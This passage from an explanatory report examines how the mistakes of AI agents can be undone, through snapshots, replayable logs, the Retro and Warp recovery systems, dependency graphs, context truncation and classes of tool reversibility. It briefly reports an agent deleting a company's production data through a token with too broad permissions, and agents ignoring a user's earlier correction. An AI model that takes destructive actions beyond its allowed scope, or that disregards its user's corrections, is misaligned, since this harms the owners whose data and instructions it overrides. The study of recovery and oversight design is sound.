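The remaining condition is permissions. An agent that manages replaceable servers has to be able to delete them, so an owner can't forbid all deletion. The agent needs permission to delete servers but not volumes or backups. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but the token at PocketOS covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

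Railway has since changed its system so that deletions ordered through a token take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. With that delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself. The delay may not cover every way of destroying a volume. After a customer accidentally replaced one in May, a reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, described the 48-hour window as applying to deleted volumes but apparently not to wiped ones. The window also helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. At Monks, an unsupervised run can last as long as the window, so a deletion in the first hour could be nearly final by the time anyone reviews it.

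## Can replaying a log remove one early mistake and keep the later work?

Restoring a snapshot loses less work if the system also kept a log of what was done after the snapshot, because a program can then redo that work. Systems that use event sourcing are built around such a log and compute their current state from it.

### Correcting an early entry

Suppose the online shop's stock log starts with a delivery of 50 lamps, when only 40 arrived. Two sales follow before anyone notices.

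| Entry | Event | Stock in the original log | Stock after a corrected replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery of 50 lamps (really 40) | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | Sale of 20 lamps | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | Sale of 15 lamps | 15 | 5 |

The owner can change the 50 to 40 and run the log again, which gives a stock of 5. Or she can leave entry 1 alone and add two entries at the end, one removing 50 lamps and one adding 40. The stock then goes from 15 to −35 and also ends at 5. Fowler's *Reversal Adjustment* describes this second method for accounts, where each wrong entry gets one new entry with the opposite sign and another with the right amount. Two entries are enough, however many others came in between, because the order of additions doesn't affect the total.

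Replay and reversing entries leave different records of the past. Suppose the shop orders more lamps whenever its stock falls below 10. After the replay, the log shows 5 lamps in stock after the second sale and no order, as if the rule had failed. Verraes (2019), in *Eventsourcing Patterns*, objects to recomputed histories for this reason. The old result may have been wrong, but the system acted on it. He recommends storing the system's decisions as events too, so that an owner can see what it decided and which figures it used. Reversing entries have a similar advantage. Dudycz, who writes about event sourcing, notes that a correction in the log also records why someone made it, and that a later correction can fix a wrong one.

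Replay doesn't help if the wrong entry is the result of a calculation. In an example from Dudycz, a hotel's log contains a calculated price of 1,526 for two guests, made up of 1,260 for the rooms, 168 for breakfast and 98 for city tax. The program had charged April's tax of 14 a night for all seven nights, although five were in March, when the tax was 9. The tax should have been 73 and the total 1,501. Replaying the log would only copy the 1,526. Someone has to notice that the calculation was wrong and redo it from the earlier entries, which still contain the dates and the room rate.

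Any later decisions that relied on the wrong total need correcting too. *Event immutability and dealing with change*, an article from Kurrent, a company that sells a database for event logs, describes fixing the source of an error as by far the easier part. Deciding what dependent components should do is harder, especially if they have already acted and the order of operations affects the result. The article adds that such errors become harder to fix the longer they go undiscovered. This is the superadditive pattern, but the article gives no measurements.

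### Messages and questions to the outside

The shop's program also sent each buyer a receipt, and replaying the log without a safeguard would send the receipts again. Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, describes a shipping company whose program notifies customs whenever a ship enters a port. He passes all such messages through a gateway, a piece of code that sends them when the program handles a new event but not when it replays an old one.

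If the history hasn't changed, the gateway only has to avoid sending messages during the replay. After a correction, it also has to compare the messages it sent with those it would have sent under the corrected history. For the lamps, the difference is one missing order to the supplier. Fowler suggests delaying messages that aren't urgent. For example, if the shop reports its sales only at the end of the month, it can correct and replay the log as often as it likes until then.

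Queries to outside systems cause a different problem. If the program looked up an exchange rate on 5 December and someone replays the event on 20 December, the calculation still needs the rate from 5 December. Some services can supply old rates. For those that can't, the gateway has to save every answer and return the saved one during replay.

Correcting an earlier event can make a saved answer out of date. In Fowler's sample code, the gateway looks up a saved cargo valuation by the event being processed and the cargo's registration code. If correcting an earlier event changed the cargo's condition, the gateway would still return the old valuation.

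### An e-mail server with undo

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe a complete system of this kind for an e-mail server. They had in mind an administrator who, for example, sets up a spam filter incorrectly and loses users' mail for days before finding the fault. Their system recovers in three steps:

1. **Rewind.** It restores a snapshot of everything on disk, including the operating system.
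2. **Repair.** The administrator changes whatever she likes, even the mail software itself.
3. **Replay.** The system carries out the users' logged actions again on the repaired server.

Brown and Patterson rewind by restoring a snapshot because inverse operations would work only if the faulty server had done its work correctly. Replaying the old disk changes would overwrite the repair, so the log records what each user asked for, such as "delete message X", rather than the effect on the disk. A separate program records these requests before they reach the mail server, so a badly configured server can't lose them.

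To record what a user intended, the system gives every message a permanent label, because mail programs refer to messages by numbers that change when other messages arrive or disappear. It then translates between the numbers and the labels. Brown and Patterson defined 13 kinds of logged action, which they call verbs. For any two verbs, the system can test whether they commute, whether they can safely run at the same time, and which should go first if they don't commute. Under their rules, two deliveries always commute, and so do actions by two users on their own mailboxes. A delivery doesn't commute with a user reading an inbox, because the new message might be in that inbox. When conflicting requests arrive together, the system holds one back until the other has finished, so the log matches the order in which the server did the work.

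Some users will have read mail that the repair then changes. Each verb therefore has three more procedures:

- The consistency check compares what the user saw originally with the result of the replay. A missing or altered message counts as an inconsistency, but a different order or an extra message doesn't.
- Compensation usually puts a message in the user's mailbox that apologises and explains the change. If a replayed action needs a folder that no longer exists, the system creates a substitute in a "Lost&Found" folder.
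- The "squash" procedure deals with what the user did next. Someone may have deleted a message because of its text, and after the repair the text may be different. The system can't know the user's reasons, so it squashes all later verbs that don't commute with the inconsistent one. This typically means cancelling the action and telling the user, who can then decide again.

Normally only verbs that delete or overwrite something change their behaviour when squashed. A user may have to delete some messages again but shouldn't lose any.

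The system doesn't log requests whose failure the user sees immediately. Suppose a user tries to create a folder with a forbidden name, sees an error and picks another name. If the first request were logged and the repaired server accepted it, a replay would create a folder that nobody wants any more.

The system can do better with incoming mail that the server wrongly rejects. It immediately notifies the sender that delivery failed and that it will keep trying, but holds back the final bounce message, typically for four hours. If the administrator repairs the server in that time, the replay delivers the mail. Once the bounce has gone out, the system must not deliver the message during a replay, because the sender may already have acted on the bounce.

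Brown and Patterson measured the system with a standard workload that simulates the daily peak of an internet provider with 10,000 users.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Added delay per session | 62 milliseconds for an empty delivery session, 484 for the median mailbox session |
| Log size | 0.45 gigabytes per 1,000 users per day |
| Time to rewind | 590 seconds, or 8 with the storage system's own restore |
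| Replay speed | 8.8 actions per second, against 6.7 arriving at the peak |

The log size is an estimate because a bug filled the real log with useless data, more than doubling its size. At the estimated size, a 120-gigabyte disk would hold about three weeks of actions. The 8-second restore destroys all later snapshots, so the undo could not have been reversed.

Replay speed is the most important figure for estimating how long a later undo takes. Half an hour of peak traffic takes about 23 minutes to replay, so a full week at that rate would take more than five days. Ordinary traffic is lighter and replays faster, but the time still grows with the length of the history. The replay reruns every user's actions, even if the mistake affected only one mailbox. Meanwhile, new mail has to wait, and users can read their mailboxes but not change them. Most of the replay time was spent opening and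 closing a connection for each action, so better engineering could make replay much faster, but the time would still grow with the length of the history.

### Running again only what changed

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. Retro was designed to keep the repair work from growing with the length of the history. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) gives kernel.org as an example of how hard it is to recover from a break-in. In 2011 the site's administrators discovered a break-in after 17 days. They kept the site offline for more than a month, reinstalled its servers and restored a backup from before the attack, which lost all later data.

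Retro uses a more detailed log than the e-mail system:

1. During normal operation, it records every request that programs make to the operating system, including the files and processes involved, and takes regular snapshots of the disk.
2. The administrator identifies the unwanted action. Retro restores only the files which that action changed, and removes the action from the history.
3. It finds the later actions that used those files. If an action's input is the same as before, Retro keeps its original result. If the input has changed, Retro runs the action again.
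4. It repeats this for everything that the repeated actions changed, until no inputs differ.

Suppose an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the file of user accounts. The administrator later adds an account for Alice, who logs in and works on a document. Alice's login read the file Eve had changed, so a simple record of dependencies would mark all of Alice's work as dependent on Eve's action. Retro reruns only the small function that looked up Alice's entry, gets the same result as before, and leaves the rest of her session alone.

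Kim and colleagues tested ten attacks. For four of the attacks, they counted how many processes, functions and files Retro had to repair with and without the comparison of inputs. The normal work at the same time involved 1,261 such items.

| Attack | Items repaired | Without comparing inputs | Questions to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the administrator's password | 7 | 724 | 1 |
| Erased traces from the system's logs | 99 | 100 | 0 |
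| Added Eve's account and altered a script that others used | 190 | 874 | 1 |
| Replaced the program that handles logins | 880 | 880 | 3 |

The first attack required repairs to up to 0.6% of the items in the normal work, and the last to up to 70%. Comparing inputs cut the repair work for the changed password by about 99%. The comparison didn't help with the replaced login program, because every later login had used that program. Retro couldn't repeat the encrypted connections from the users' own computers, so it prompted the administrator to redo each session by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this wouldn't be practical on a real system.

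The other six attacks came from tests of an earlier recovery system, Taser, which traces the files an attack may have affected and rolls them back. Each of Taser's settings either undid legitimate work or missed part of the damage in some of the six cases, while Retro repaired all six correctly. In one, an attacker changed records in a database and a legitimate user then ran a script that updated other records. Retro restored the database and ran the script again without user input. In another, an administrator had installed the wrong browser plugin, and Retro couldn't repeat the browsing that followed. It prompted the user to redo it, but he ignored the prompt because the browsing had changed nothing worth keeping.

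Kim and colleagues state that six of the ten cases needed no input from a person, but their case-by-case results show only five, so about half the repairs were fully automatic. Most of the input concerned network connections, because Retro could replay its own computer's side of a connection but not the other side.

Another test separates the effect of dependence from that of the history's length. An attacker added a line to a log file, and a legitimate program later changed the same file. The repair took 0.3 seconds when Retro had recorded 399 actions, and 4.7 seconds when the same attack was among the 5.7 million actions of a large software build. The history was about 14,000 times longer, but the repair took about 16 times as long, which the paper rounds down to ten. The e-mail server would have had to replay everything in between.

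This is good evidence that the work needed to undo an early mistake later can depend much more on how many actions relied on it than on how many were taken in total. But the evidence comes from a single artificial attack with very few consequences, and it doesn't show how quickly consequences build up in practice. Kim and colleagues assume that someone will promptly notice an attack with wide effects. Otherwise, they write, Retro would have to rerun large parts of the system and ask a person many questions.

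Retro also uses processing time and disk space for every action, whether or not anyone ever undoes it. A website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower with Retro and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day, though a spare processor core removed almost all the delay. The heaviest workloads ran 89% to 127% slower on one core and produced 100 to 150 gigabytes a day. When Retro runs out of space, it deletes its oldest logs and can no longer undo anything from that time. A 2-terabyte disk would hold more than a year of logs for the conference site but only about two weeks for the heaviest workloads.

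### From one computer to many services

Replaying the same actions through the same program reproduces the same mistake. To avoid any repeatable fault, the environment, the input or the program has to change, according to the University of Washington lecture notes *undo & selective replay*. Retro changes the input by leaving out an action, but the administrator has to find that action first. Warp, a system for web applications by several of the researchers behind Retro, can change the program instead.

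Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011) describe retroactive patching in *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications*. The administrator gives the Warp system a security fix, and Warp restores the affected parts of the database and repeats later legitimate actions as though the website had always had the fix. The administrator doesn't have to know which requests were attacks, or even that there were any. A shop owner could use the same idea for an agent's faulty discount formula, correcting the formula once and letting the system find the orders it had affected.

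In tests on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, Warp recovered from several common kinds of attack without changes to MediaWiki's code. With Warp running, the site could handle 24% to 27% fewer requests, and Warp stored 2 to 3.2 gigabytes a day. According to notes in GUI Testing Wiki's *intrusion recovery for database backed web applications*, an administrator has to resolve conflicts between the repaired data and later actions. Warp can't take back private data that someone has already seen, though it can help to identify the users affected. It also requires an extension in each user's browser, and its logs may contain sensitive information.

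When services pass data to each other, a repair in one may have to continue in the next. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system designed to do this even when some services are unavailable. Some services may then be repaired while others still hold the old data, so the designers had to decide what consistency the system could guarantee in the meantime. A repair can spread only to services that accept repair requests. If the shop's supplier has an ordinary ordering system, the owner still has to cancel a wrong order in the usual way.

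All three systems depend on information about which actions affected which data. *Sanare Pluggable Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications* describes a later system that trains a neural network to match incoming requests with the database commands they caused. It doesn't require changes to the application's code, so it is easier to install on an existing website, but a missed match could leave part of the damage in place.

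### Keeping old events usable

A log from three years ago is useful for replay only if a program can still process it. Fowler distinguishes three kinds of change to the program:

- A new feature can simply process the old events again and produce its results for the past.
- A bug fix can do the same, and the application's own data will then be as it should have been. Messages that the faulty version sent to other systems still need correcting.
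- If a rule changes over time, the program has to keep the old one. When a fee rises from 10 dollars to 15 on 18 November, a replay must charge 10 for everything before that date.

The second and third can occur together. A company may need to reverse an August charge under the faulty rules it was using in October, then charge again under August's rules as it now understands them. Fowler warns programmers to avoid this unless they really need it.

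The format of the events changes too. If the shop once stored addresses in one field and now uses three, its program has to handle both kinds of order, or someone has to convert the old entries. Each format adds code to maintain, and an agent that often reorganises data would add formats quickly.

Replaying from the first event becomes slow as the log grows. Fowler suggests saving the computed state regularly, such as every night, and replaying only the events since then. This makes it faster to recover from a crash, but not to correct an entry from two years ago, because every state saved after that entry contains its effects. He also warns that retroactive correction is very hard to add to a system that wasn't built with event sourcing. Owners therefore have to build the log before they know whether they will need it, which is easier to justify for a company's accounts than for a website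 that an agent builds in an afternoon.

### Old decisions or new ones

An agent's call to its language model resembles Fowler's exchange-rate query, because the result affects what happens next and repeating the call may produce a different result. The developer therefore has to decide whether a replay should use the model's recorded output or generate a new one.

After a crash, reusing recorded outputs is usually better than calling the model again. Nothing in the history was wrong, so the recorded outputs return the agent to where it was without paying the model's provider again or risking a different decision. Durable execution, which Prakash recommends for long-running agents such as the one that orders stock for a manufacturer, works this way. The software saves the result of each completed step and supplies it again when the program restarts.

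Other recent designs combine the two choices or make new decisions from some point onwards:

| Design | Before the point of return | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Recorded outputs | New outputs, with a note on what went wrong |
| The log proposed in *ACRFence* | Recorded state from a checkpoint | New requests, but a recorded reply if a request means the same as an earlier one |
| The better method in *Revisable by Design* | Completed actions stay in place | New actions from the earliest conflict onwards |

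None of the three corrects an early step while keeping the later steps that were still right. *ACRFence* comes closest to keeping them, but it is meant to preserve earlier effects and doesn't correct the decisions behind them.

If the shop's owner corrects the price at step 1 and replays the recorded outputs of the other nine steps, the result will still include the 40-cent quote, just as a replay would copy the hotel's wrong total. The hotel could recalculate its tax with a formula, but the shop would need the model to generate a new quote.

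If the model makes every later decision again, it can use the right price, but it may also change things that were fine. Suppose each new output has a 5% chance of differing in an important way unrelated to the price. Over nine steps, the chance of at least one such change is 37%, and over fifty steps it is 92%. For example, the product pages might get a different layout, and employees who had already checked them would have to do so again.

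Kim and colleagues met a small version of this problem with ordinary software. Linux gives each user account a number, and Alice's number depended on whether Eve's account already existed. If Retro had removed Eve's account and repeated the command that created Alice's, Alice would have received a different number, and Retro would have had to rerun her entire session. The researchers changed Retro to try the old number first, which they could do because they knew the choice of number didn't matter. A language model makes many such arbitrary choices, in wording, file names and the order of its work, and nobody has listed which of them matter.

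Retro's method of comparing inputs would keep a recorded output if the model's input was unchanged and generate a new one otherwise. But an agent's input is usually its whole context, including earlier replies and tool results. Once the wrong price has appeared there, correcting it changes the input to every later step, even one that had nothing to do with prices. Comparing inputs would then save nothing, as happened with the computer whose login program was replaced. Looking up recorded outputs by step number, much as Fowler's gateway looks up old valuations, would keep too much, because it would return the 40-cent quote.

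Comparing outputs doesn't solve this either. The software could generate each step again and stop when the new output matched the old one, but it would have to generate the new output before it could compare them. Outputs with the same meaning also rarely use exactly the same words, so a person or a second model would have to judge whether they match. To save most of the work, the software has to determine in advance which information each step needs and give the model only that.

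Under Brown and Patterson's more cautious squash procedure, the software would keep all the recorded decisions, hold back any that delete or overwrite something, and give the owner a list of decisions that might have depended on the wrong price. If the agent had logged the figures behind each decision, as Verraes recommends, she could quickly find the quote and the discounts by searching the log for the price. She would be less likely to find the payment limit from step 6, because the agent based it on typical order totals and the log entry might contain only those totals, not the price of a lamp.

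## How independent can an agent's steps be made?

The owner could easily miss the payment limit because nothing in the log connects it to the price of a lamp. A dependency graph shows the connection. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second used something the first produced. One arrow runs from the prices to the checkout, and another runs from the checkout to the payment limit because the agent based the limit on the checkout's totals. The limit therefore depends on the prices, even though the agent never looked at a price when setting it.

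In the formula for the shop example, D(S) was the set of later steps that depend on the removed steps S. On the graph, these are all the steps reachable from S by following arrows. If the owner wants to keep all of them, removing one step late takes 1 unit, plus 1 for each step reachable from it.

The number of arrows matters much less than which steps they connect. If each of the ten steps uses only the result of the one before it, the graph has 9 arrows. If each uses every earlier result, it has 45. Removing each step separately affects a total of 55 steps in both cases, counting the removed steps themselves, because every later step depends directly or indirectly on the one removed.

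| How the ten steps depend on each other | Cost of removing step 1 | Total for ten single removals |
|---|---|---|
| No step uses another's result | 1 | 10 |
| Five independent pairs | 2 | 15 |
| Nine steps each use only step 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Links that a real shop might have | 10 | 30 |
| Each step uses every earlier one | 10 | 55 |

With five pairs, the undo cost is 2 for the first step of each pair and 1 for the second, so the total is 5 × 3 = 15. If n steps form independent groups of g steps, and each step depends on all the earlier ones in its group, the total is n(g + 1)/2. For 100 steps, the total is 150 in pairs and 5,050 in a single group. The pairs are still superadditive by the definition, but their total stays at one and a half times the immediate undo costs however long the run gets. Undo costs grow in proportion to the number of steps as long as the groups stay small.

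The row for a real shop assumes that the prices feed into the discounts, the delivery threshold, the product pages, the stock plan, the quotes and the income forecast. The discounts, threshold and pages feed into the checkout, which determines the payment limits. The quotes also use the discounts, and the forecast uses the stock plan. The cost of removing the delivery threshold falls from 8 in the original example to 3, but the cost of removing the prices stays at 10. Separating the steps makes most mistakes easier to undo, but it doesn't help when the mistake is in a decision that all the others depend on, and agents often make that kind of decision early.

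These figures are upper limits, because a dependent step may not need repair. Retro left most of Alice's session alone when her login gave the same result as before.

### The domino effect

When programs exchange messages but save their checkpoints independently, their dependencies can also force them to discard far more work than the original fault affected. Brian Randell described this domino effect in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975).

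Suppose a pricing program and a stock program both start at 9:00. The pricing program saves checkpoints at 9:20 and 9:40, and sends messages to the stock program at 9:05, 9:25 and 9:45. The stock program saves checkpoints at 9:10 and 9:30, and sends messages back at 9:15 and 9:35. At 9:50 the pricing program fails.

1. The pricing program returns to 9:40. At that point it hadn't sent its 9:45 message, but the stock program has already acted on it.
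2. The stock program returns to 9:30, its last checkpoint before that message. This cancels the message it sent at 9:35.
3. The pricing program's 9:40 checkpoint includes the effects of the 9:35 message, so the program has to go back to 9:20. This cancels its 9:25 message.
4. The stock program returns to 9:10, which cancels its 9:15 message. The pricing program then returns to 9:00, and so does the stock program.

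Both programs have lost fifty minutes of work to a failure that should have erased only ten minutes of one program's work. The stock program can't keep the cancelled messages, because the pricing program may send different ones when it runs again.

Coordinated checkpoints prevent this by having the programs save a matching set of states, in which no program has received a message that its sender has not yet sent. In a method that Chandy and Lamport published in 1985, one program saves its state and sends a marker to the others. When the first marker reaches a program, it saves its own state and passes markers on before it handles anything sent after the marker. The programs also record any messages still on their way. After a failure, they all return to the latest complete set and never have to go back further. However, a program with no connection to the failure may also lose its recent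 work.

Message logs avoid that loss. Each program stores the messages it receives, and after a crash it returns to its own checkpoint and processes them again in the same order. This brings it back to its state before the crash, and the other programs can carry on. The method works only if a program always does the same thing with the same messages, so an agent's log would need to include the language model's outputs. It also helps only with crashes, since replaying the messages would send out any wrong price again.

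Agents that work together could run into the domino effect if each had its own checkpoints. AgentRewind restores one agent's folder and context, but that alone wouldn't correct what the agent had already told another.

### Keeping the groups small

Engineers can cut the paths in a dependency graph in several ways. One is to give each component a narrow interface, which accepts only a few kinds of request from other components. For example, product pages that look up each price in the price table never hold a copy that would need correcting. This doesn't help with step 8, because a quote has to state a number.

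Programmers who run several coding agents can keep the agents' unfinished work separate by giving each one its own copy of the project and merging the results later. Until the merge, undoing an agent's work means deleting its copy, however many steps it took. After the merge, other work starts to build on the agent's changes, so checking them first can avoid a lot of repair.

When two steps have to change the same data, programmers can often choose operations that commute, such as subtracting the number of lamps sold from the stock instead of writing a new stock level. But a step that reads the data can still depend on the steps that changed it. If an agent orders more lamps because the stock has fallen below 10, that order depends on every sale before it.

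A developer can also divide a long run into short tasks and start each with a fresh context that contains only a brief description of the work. This limits g directly, provided that the descriptions don't carry the same mistake from task to task. The descriptions are at least short enough for a person to check for such mistakes.

Separating an agent's steps can stop a mistake from spreading, but it can also keep out the information that would have revealed the mistake. For example, a shop might be offering a lamp for 40 cents that it bought for 20 dollars. An agent that took the prices from suppliers' invoices might notice this when it drafts a quote, but an agent that received only the price table has no way to.

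### Hyrum's law

For a narrow interface to work, people and programs must rely only on its documented behaviour. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, documented or not. Engineers call this Hyrum's law.

For example, a price table might list products in the order someone entered them. Nobody has promised to keep that order, but the home page displays whichever lamp comes first. If the owner corrects the prices by deleting the rows and entering them again, the home page may start to feature a different lamp. The repair would then have caused a fault in a component that seemed unconnected with the prices. The designers of the programming language Go randomized the order in which a program goes through the entries in a built-in lookup table, so that programmers can't come to rely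 on it.

A graph drawn from documented links can therefore leave out real dependencies. It probably misses few for a table that two pages use, and many more for a public service with thousands of users. The number missed also tends to grow with time. The longer a step stays in place, the more time people have to start relying on its accidental features, so it can become harder to undo even if the agent does nothing more.

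AI agents may be especially likely to create such dependencies because they often learn how a tool works by trying commands and reading the results. Those results don't show which behaviour is promised and which is accidental.

### Everything in the context is an input

A program usually reads particular files or tables, so a log can record what each step used. A language model, however, reads its entire context before every decision. Each step in the dependency graph therefore has an arrow from every earlier step whose text is still in the context, which is the arrangement that gives the figure of 55. Most of those earlier steps probably don't affect a given decision, but nobody can tell from the log which ones do.

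Suppose the agent starts work on the shop by reading an outdated help page, which says that the shop delivers only within its own country. The agent then chooses a payment provider that accepts only domestic cards, leaves customs information off the product pages, and drafts quotes without foreign delivery. These three pieces of work may share no file or table, but they are all wrong because the agent relied on the same false sentence.

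### Can cutting the context remove a false belief?

Zhai and colleagues argue that such beliefs never prevent an agent's work from being undone. They divide an agent's state into two parts. The first is the state of the world, which may be impossible to restore. The second is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, which they describe as "always rollbackable via context truncation", that is, by deleting everything in the context after a chosen point.

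This is true of restoration if the agent's beliefs are stored only in its context. If the developer deletes everything from the help page onwards, the model no longer receives the false sentence. But that also deletes the true things the agent learned afterwards, so truncating the context has the same drawback as restoring a snapshot.

The developer also has to know where to cut the context, and the rule that Zhai and colleagues propose would miss the help page. When the user changes the instructions, their program looks for the earliest conflicting action that can't be exactly reversed, such as a sent e-mail, and cuts the context just before it. It skips actions that only read something, because these leave the world unchanged, and actions with an exact inverse, such as creating a draft. In the shop, the program would find the first quote that wrongly left out foreign delivery and go back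 to the step before it. The help page would stay in the context, and the unsuitable payment provider might stay in place.

Their proof that this is the best place to cut assumes that reading and exactly reversible actions don't determine whether the earlier part of the run fits the new instructions. They call this a reasonable approximation because a model can redo its reasoning from valid context. They add that the language model that checks compatibility can take relevant information from earlier reading into account. But the program applies that check only to actions that can't be exactly reversed, so a false statement the agent read can never be the conflict that determines where to cut.

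The experiment didn't test this case. Every change was a new instruction from the user, such as replacing an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue, that contradicted something the agent had just sent. The eight earlier steps were searches and drafts, and keeping them was usually sensible because the search results were still true. The same rule would also have kept a false search result.

Keeping the earlier steps evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well. On DeepSeek-V3, the selective method and a complete restart produced work of about the same quality. On Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the selective method scored 2.07 out of 5, below a complete restart (2.48) and about the same as ignoring the new instruction altogether (2.08). There were only 60 runs per method, and the old context isn't the only possible explanation for the selective method's lower score.

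Other tests by Zhai and colleagues fit the dependency graph better. They used a scripted stand-in for a language model and varied when the new instruction arrived. The selective method discarded more actions when the instruction came later, with an average of 0.49 if it came right after the first action without an exact inverse, 1.28 if it came about 90% of the way through, and 2.10 if it came after all such actions were finished. Making the plans up to six times longer hardly changed the number of discarded actions.

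Adding a correction to the context and leaving the false sentence in place would avoid having to decide where to cut, but agents may not follow the correction. *Always-On Agents* cites work by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when it was present and they had recalled it.

### Keeping the lessons after a rollback

Deleting all of an agent's later beliefs has another disadvantage, which is that the agent may make the same mistake again. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe a system that restores the environment and the context but keeps selected lessons in a separate memory:

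1. The system saves a checkpoint before each action.
2. A second call to the same language model reviews the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if the agent asks for a rollback.
3. If the reviewer decides to go back, the system first identifies the part of the run that probably caused the failure. Within that part, it looks for the latest checkpoint that no longer contains the problem.
4. It updates the memory, which holds the goal, facts about the environment, results of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It then restores the checkpoint and lets the agent continue.

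The memory deliberately leaves out the agent's current state because a rollback can change it. "I am holding the soap" may no longer be true afterwards, while "the first cabinet contains a candle" probably still is.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. With each of the three language models they used, its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. They also switched off each half of the system on the 271 science tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

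| Language model | Ordinary agent | Lessons only | Rollback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

For DeepSeek-V3, each half alone added less than 3 points, while the two together added almost 9. AgentRewind similarly completed far fewer tasks without its note about what had gone wrong. To recover well, an agent therefore needs some information from the work it has abandoned. But using that information makes the next attempt depend on the failed one, and false lessons can carry over along with true ones.

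Yu and colleagues give an example of this. An agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, and because it could hold only one thing, every later attempt to pick something up produced the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer's instructions included considering whether the agent's own state was blocking an action. But the reviewer attributed the failures to the sink and the objects, and the memory ended up with several entries saying that the cloth could not be used.

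The first rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was still holding the towel, which the system counted as useful progress. The fourth went back to the beginning, when the agent's hand was empty. The environment was now correct, but the memory still contained a warning against the cloth, and the agent immediately picked up the towel again. After nine rollbacks in total, it ran out of steps without finishing the task.

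In another run, an agent had to make red paper and had found a recipe for it, which was to mix paper with red paint. The idea that it was using the wrong name for the paper kept recurring in its memory. It tried 39 commands on the paper under different names but never tried "mix". The rollbacks mostly went to sensible points, but the lessons gave the agent no reason to do anything different.

The researchers picked these cases to illustrate failure, so the cases don't show how often false lessons survive. They do show that restoring an agent's surroundings and context isn't always enough. The reviewer's instructions include the warning "Rollback cannot fix a belief", because the memory survives the rollback. Restoration was also easy in these tests. In two of the three benchmarks, the system could restart a simulation and repeat the earlier actions. Yu and colleagues note that their method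 can't retract an e-mail.

### Memory that lasts beyond one run

Many agents keep memory between runs, and truncating the current context doesn't erase it. If the agent saved the delivery rule from the old help page, it may apply the rule next month to an otherwise unrelated task. The dependency graph then spans several runs, and starting with a fresh context no longer makes them independent.

Few researchers have built ways to reverse changes to an agent's stored information. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on persistent memory and state in agents. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it required.

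The survey describes these counts as estimates for its own collection, not a census of the field. However, most of its search rounds targeted neglected topics such as rollback and deletion, so the small number is unlikely to come from a failure to look for them. The 27 systems include some that restore a stored fact, some that compensate for a half-finished task, and some that try to reverse an action already taken outside the agent, so fewer than 27 could undo the effects of a false memory on the outside world.

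Correcting the stored fact is often easy, but finding everything derived from it is harder. According to *Always-On Agents*, memory systems commonly condense old records into summaries and drop the source of each statement. They may also turn a successful run into a reusable procedure. Systems rarely check these derived copies when someone corrects or deletes the original record. Some experimental agents store what they learn by adjusting the language model's parameters, so nobody can delete a single fact the way they would delete a row from a table.

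The survey proposes that every stored record carry its source and every action carry a reference to the records that justified it, which amounts to storing the dependency graph as the agent works. An owner who discovered a false record would then have a limited list of decisions to check. The list would be only as accurate as these references. A program can log which records the model received, but some of them will have made no difference, and the model's own account of which ones mattered may be wrong. If the agent had read the delivery rule at the start of every run, the list would include everything it had done since it first did so.

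## How much of what agents do can take place in such environments?

Snapshots, replayable logs and separate contexts help only with actions taken in environments that have them. Two sets of figures from 2026 give a rough idea of how much of an agent's work could take place in such environments. Waghmare and Sufi classified the tools that agents can call, and Anthropic classified calls that agents had made.

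### Classifying the tools

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and services. Each tool belongs to one of five classes, depending on what someone with the agent's existing permissions could still do after a successful call.

| Class | After a successful call | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
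|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then report | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
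| R4, irreversible | The call has disclosed something, destroyed data for good or had another effect that nobody can recall or offset | Never act alone | 115 |

About 62% of the tools only read. Of the 203 that change something, 31 (15%) are classed as exactly restorable and 115 (57%) as irreversible.

The researchers drafted these labels with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. He agreed with the draft label for 75, chose a more pessimistic class for 67 and a more optimistic one for six. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable, but he put only two tools in that class. For 139 of the ratings he approved AI suggestions in batches, so his review isn't an independent check. Some differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change before anyone reverses it. The number of restorable tools therefore depends heavily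 on how strictly a reviewer applies the conditions.

The labels also describe the tools as they are now, and better engineering could change some of the labels. The registry classes a tool that updates SQLite databases as irreversible because each update is final as soon as the tool returns. In the researchers' trials, saving the old value beforehand made such an update reversible. Their rules let an owner move a tool of this kind to R1 if software confirms before every call that it has saved the earlier state. The rules don't allow this for a tool that sends content to outsiders, because a backup can't undo the disclosure.

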